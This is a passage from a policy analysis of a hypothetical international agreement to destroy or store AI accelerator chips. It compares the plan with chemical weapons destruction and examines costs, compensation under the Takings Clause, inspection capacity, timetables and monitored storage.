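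Hidden stocks would be a bigger problem than they were for chemical weapons, because small groups of chips hidden in different places can work together over a network. This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres.

Destroying AI chips would also make any hidden ones matter more. Smugglers had taken roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which is little more than 1 per cent of today's world stock. If governments destroyed 99 per cent of all other chips but missed the smuggled ones, those would make up more than half of the chips left.

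### What would it cost?

Three costs are easy to confuse: the work of shredding the chips, the value of what they would have produced, and any payment to their owners.

Nobody appears to have published a price for shredding accelerators under inspection, so any figure is a guess. If there are 30 million chips, and removing, testing and shredding each one costs $100, the total is $3 billion. Even at $1,000 a chip it would be $30 billion, less than the $41.7 billion Congress provided for destroying American chemical weapons.

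The chips are worth much more than that. The draft agreement prices 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,250 each. At that price, the whole American chemical programme cost as much as 1.3 million H100s. Prices have changed since then. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* uses an average purchase price of $25,000. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* gives a retail range of $25,000 to $40,000 from mid-2024 into early 2026. HOBI's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, a vendor article, reports $15,000 to $20,000 for used ones.

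| Price basis | Price of one H100 | H100s equal to $41.7 billion | Share of a world stock of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, 2025 | $31,250 | 1.3 million | 2.7% |
| Epoch AI, average purchase | $25,000 | 1.7 million | 3.3% |
| Philpot, top of retail range | $40,000 | 1.0 million | 2.1% |
| HOBI, used | $15,000 to $20,000 | 2.1 to 2.8 million | 4.2% to 5.6% |

The used prices are the most relevant to compensation but the least reliable. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) warns that such figures do not come from independently observed sales.

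Multiplying the world stock, in H100-equivalents, by the price of an H100 would overstate the stock's value, because other chips offer the same computing power for less. In Epoch AI's data for 2024, AMD's MI300X cost about $9,500 per H100-equivalent and Google's TPU v6e about $4,400, although the TPU figure is only what Google paid its suppliers. A stock of 50 million H100-equivalents would be worth $220 billion at $4,400 each and $1 trillion at $20,000 each.

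The upper figure is plausible. Zeoli reports that the four largest buyers invested $230 billion in 2024 and $380 billion in 2025, and expected to invest about $670 billion in 2026. Some of this spending is on buildings and power supplies, which would also lose much of their value without the chips.

The income a chip would have earned is another measure of the loss. An H100 earns about $14,000 a year at October's rent and Zeoli's running costs, so it could earn back a used price of $15,000 to $20,000 in under a year and a half. Buyers presumably pay so little because they expect rents to fall and because a chip is useless without a data centre.

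Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that old chips are worth less than their owners claim, because newer chips do far more work for the same electricity and too few buyers exist for the old ones. When it appeared, H100 rents had fallen about 70 per cent from their peak, but they then recovered. According to Zeoli, the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 the following March. Barkr, a vendor that tracks resale prices, recorded its highest prices yet that month. If demand weakens, the argument may still prove right, and compensation would then cost less.

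### Would governments have to pay the owners?

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the US government to pay for private property it takes. It is less clear whether ordering someone to destroy their property counts as taking it. The closest recent precedent involves bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire rapidly.

After a gunman used bump stocks to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, the federal government classified the devices as machine guns. Owners had 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, according to inversecondemnation's *Allegation that govt ordered destruction of bump stocks pleaded physical takings claim* (2025). Some destroyed theirs and then sued for compensation.

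The owners lost in both courts. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government, ruled that the state's "police power" allowed it to ban dangerous items without paying. In 2021 an appeals court agreed that the government owed nothing, but the majority held that this was because the owners had never had an established right to keep the devices, according to the opinion reproduced in Fed Circuit Blog's *Opinions orders October 1 2021* (2021). Judge Wallach disagreed with that reasoning and would have relied on the police power.

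The government's position has since weakened. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided that bump stocks are not machine guns, and the Court of Federal Claims then let claims of this kind go ahead. In a June 2026 ruling on 85,000 bump stocks, that court rejected the government's argument that an order to destroy or surrender property "does not physically invade or appropriate that property", according to inversecondemnation's *Govt ordering destruction of bump stocks could be a physical taking* (2026). The ruling did not award any money.

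Chip owners would probably have a better case for compensation than the bump stock owners did in 2021, because no law banned keeping accelerators when they bought them. The government could still argue that the chips were too dangerous to leave in private hands, but that would be difficult while most of them were running ordinary services.

According to Lawfare, xAI has already invoked the clause, arguing that a California law on disclosing training data took its trade secrets without compensation. A federal court refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and xAI appealed.

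About three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so compensation there might cost between $165 billion and $750 billion. Paying it would move the loss from shareholders to taxpayers without adding to the overall loss.

A government could pay owners less if it gave them notice. In Zeoli's example, an H100 bought in 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned back more than that in two years. At today's rents, that would take about three years. But the chips would keep running during a three-year notice period, which would defeat the purpose if the government thinks they are dangerous.

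### How fast could inspectors destroy the chips?

Destroying 30 million chips in a year would mean shredding about 82,000 a day. A hundred sites would each handle about 820 a day, not many more than the 650 artillery shells a day that Pueblo averaged. Shredding chips is much easier than draining mustard agent from shells, so each site should be able to sustain that rate.

There might not be enough inspectors. If one inspector could identify and watch the destruction of 200 chips a day, inspecting the destruction of all the chips would take 150,000 inspector days. The OPCW used about 236,000 inspector days at chemical weapons destruction plants, but over 26 years. To finish in one year, a new agency would need almost 700 inspectors from the start.

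These rates are assumptions, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for the work to take as long as the chemical programmes. The American and Russian programmes were slow largely because the agent was inside explosive munitions and the owners argued about how to get it out. Their record therefore does not show that all disarmament has to be slow.

Other parts of a chip programme could still take time. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days to find and gather the chips, which seems optimistic for small groups. Hospitals, banks and other users would also need time to replace the services they depend on.

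### What would the Convention's timetable achieve?

Applied to chips, the Convention's ten-year schedule would fail unless production stopped.

Figures in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* imply sales of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, sales in the last quarter of 2026 would be about 11 million. The table uses the very cautious assumption that quarterly sales then stop growing.

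| Years after the start | Share destroyed | Destroyed, million H100-equivalents | Newly sold, million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 0.5 | 135 |
| 5 | 20% | 10 | 225 |
| 7 | 45% | 22.5 | 315 |
| 10 | 100% | 50 | 450 |

If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would be about 16 times larger by the third year. Factories would then need about six hours to replace the first 1 per cent.

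That pace may not last. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, although they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Spending on chips also cannot keep multiplying for a decade. But even with no growth, companies would buy nine new units of computing power for every one destroyed.

The chips' age makes a ten-year deadline weaker still. Zeoli reports that Google and Microsoft retired earlier models from their clouds after seven to nine years, though the chips still worked. He calculates that if sales have been growing by 50 per cent a year, the average chip is now under two years old. By the final deadline, most of today's chips would be about twelve years old, and their owners would probably have retired them anyway.

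Some chips last longer. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, which is still only nine years after the model's release in 2020.

Owners replace working chips because better ones become available. If production halted, they would keep the old ones, and few of those would fail. Zeoli found that staff at a University of Illinois computing centre replaced 0.36 per cent of A100s and 0.82 per cent of H100s each year. At the higher rate, 92 per cent of chips would still work after ten years.

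That estimate is probably too high, because it comes from only six replacements and old chips may fail faster. But many faults are temporary. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 chips at the same centre and describes many errors that staff could clear by resetting a chip or restarting its server. The average server was available 99.5 per cent of the time.

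Under a halt, a destruction deadline would therefore remove chips that owners would otherwise keep using for many years. Those chips would also become scarcer and more valuable, so compensating owners would cost more. A government could limit that cost by basing payments on prices from before it announced the halt.

Even with a halt, the Convention's stages would be too slow, because a country could keep 99 per cent of its chips until just before the five-year deadline. By the draft agreement's arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the limit above which training is banned. Half a million, or 1 per cent of the world stock, would take about half an hour if they could all work together at full speed.

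A faster schedule might be to stop production at once, count the accelerators in Scher and colleagues' 120 days, destroy a small trial batch in the following month and finish within two years. This schedule has no precedent, and the dates after the count are guesses based on the shredding rates above.

### Would the deadlines slip?

Russia and the United States missed the Convention's final deadline without a penalty, but deadlines for destroying chips would not necessarily slip in the same way.

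Most governments excused the delays because they attributed them to technical and economic problems. A country that was late in shredding chips would have fewer excuses, so other countries could more reasonably treat lateness as a sign of cheating, and might therefore be more willing to impose a penalty.

But owners would also be more tempted to delay, because working chips earn money. The obvious remedy is to make owners switch the chips off before destruction begins. By waiting, they would then gain only the chance that the government might change its mind.

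Penalties would still be hard to impose on the United States and China, since the draft agreement gives each of them a veto. A treaty could avoid a vote by letting either country pause its own destruction whenever the other missed a target. That might encourage both to comply, but a dispute over one late shipment could also stop the whole programme.

### Would the last tenth cost the most?

The last tenth of the American chemical stockpile cost about five times as much per ton to destroy as the rest, mainly because of the fixed cost of a new plant at each small site and the long search for alternatives to incineration. Neither would apply to destroying AI accelerators with a shredder that can travel by lorry.

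Finding the last chips could still be expensive. Inspectors would start with the data centres of a few large companies, where they could check thousands of chips in one visit. Later they would have to look for groups of a few dozen in offices, universities and warehouses.

Governments could decide not to finish that search. The draft agreement already leaves groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. A similar exemption would greatly reduce the inspection needed, but someone could secretly link many small groups together.

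### Would staged cuts build trust?

Destroying a small batch first, like the Convention's 1 per cent, would be useful for chips too, because inspectors could test their methods on real equipment and both sides could agree on what counts as destroyed.

Long gaps between stages would be dangerous, though. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The Convention's stages were two or three years apart. A country that destroyed its chips early in a stage could lose its lead well before the next deadline, when it would learn that its rival had destroyed nothing. Stages for chips would have to last weeks or months, and both sides would have to be able to see the results throughout.

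If the United States and China destroyed equal percentages of their chips at each stage, the United States would also keep its large lead until the last one. Negotiators might agree on equal ceilings instead, as Bush and Gorbachev did in 1990, but the United States would then have to destroy most of its chips before China destroyed any.

### Would governments prefer monitored storage?

Chips in a locked warehouse, unlike ageing munitions, are harmless, so governments could take longer over destruction without putting anyone nearby at risk.

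Storage could also be reversed. If researchers later found a safe way to develop advanced AI, owners could get their chips back, and a government would probably owe them less compensation than if it had destroyed the chips. A country that suspected its rival of cheating could ask for its own chips back.

That is also the main objection. A government that seized a warehouse could install the chips in servers again, perhaps within weeks. Scher and colleagues reply that gathering chips makes them easier for other countries to watch and, if necessary, disable, which should deter a government from seizing them. They make this argument for chips that stay in use under supervision, but it seems stronger for chips in storage, because inspectors would not have to work out what the chips were computing and would have more warning if someone moved them.

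A government that doubted its rivals would act in time should prefer destruction. Other governments would probably accept storage first, since it is quicker to arrange and easier to reverse. They would need to set a firm date for deciding what to do next, because temporary storage can last a long time. Congress first ordered the Army to destroy its chemical weapons in 1985, and some were still in bunkers in Kentucky 37 years later.
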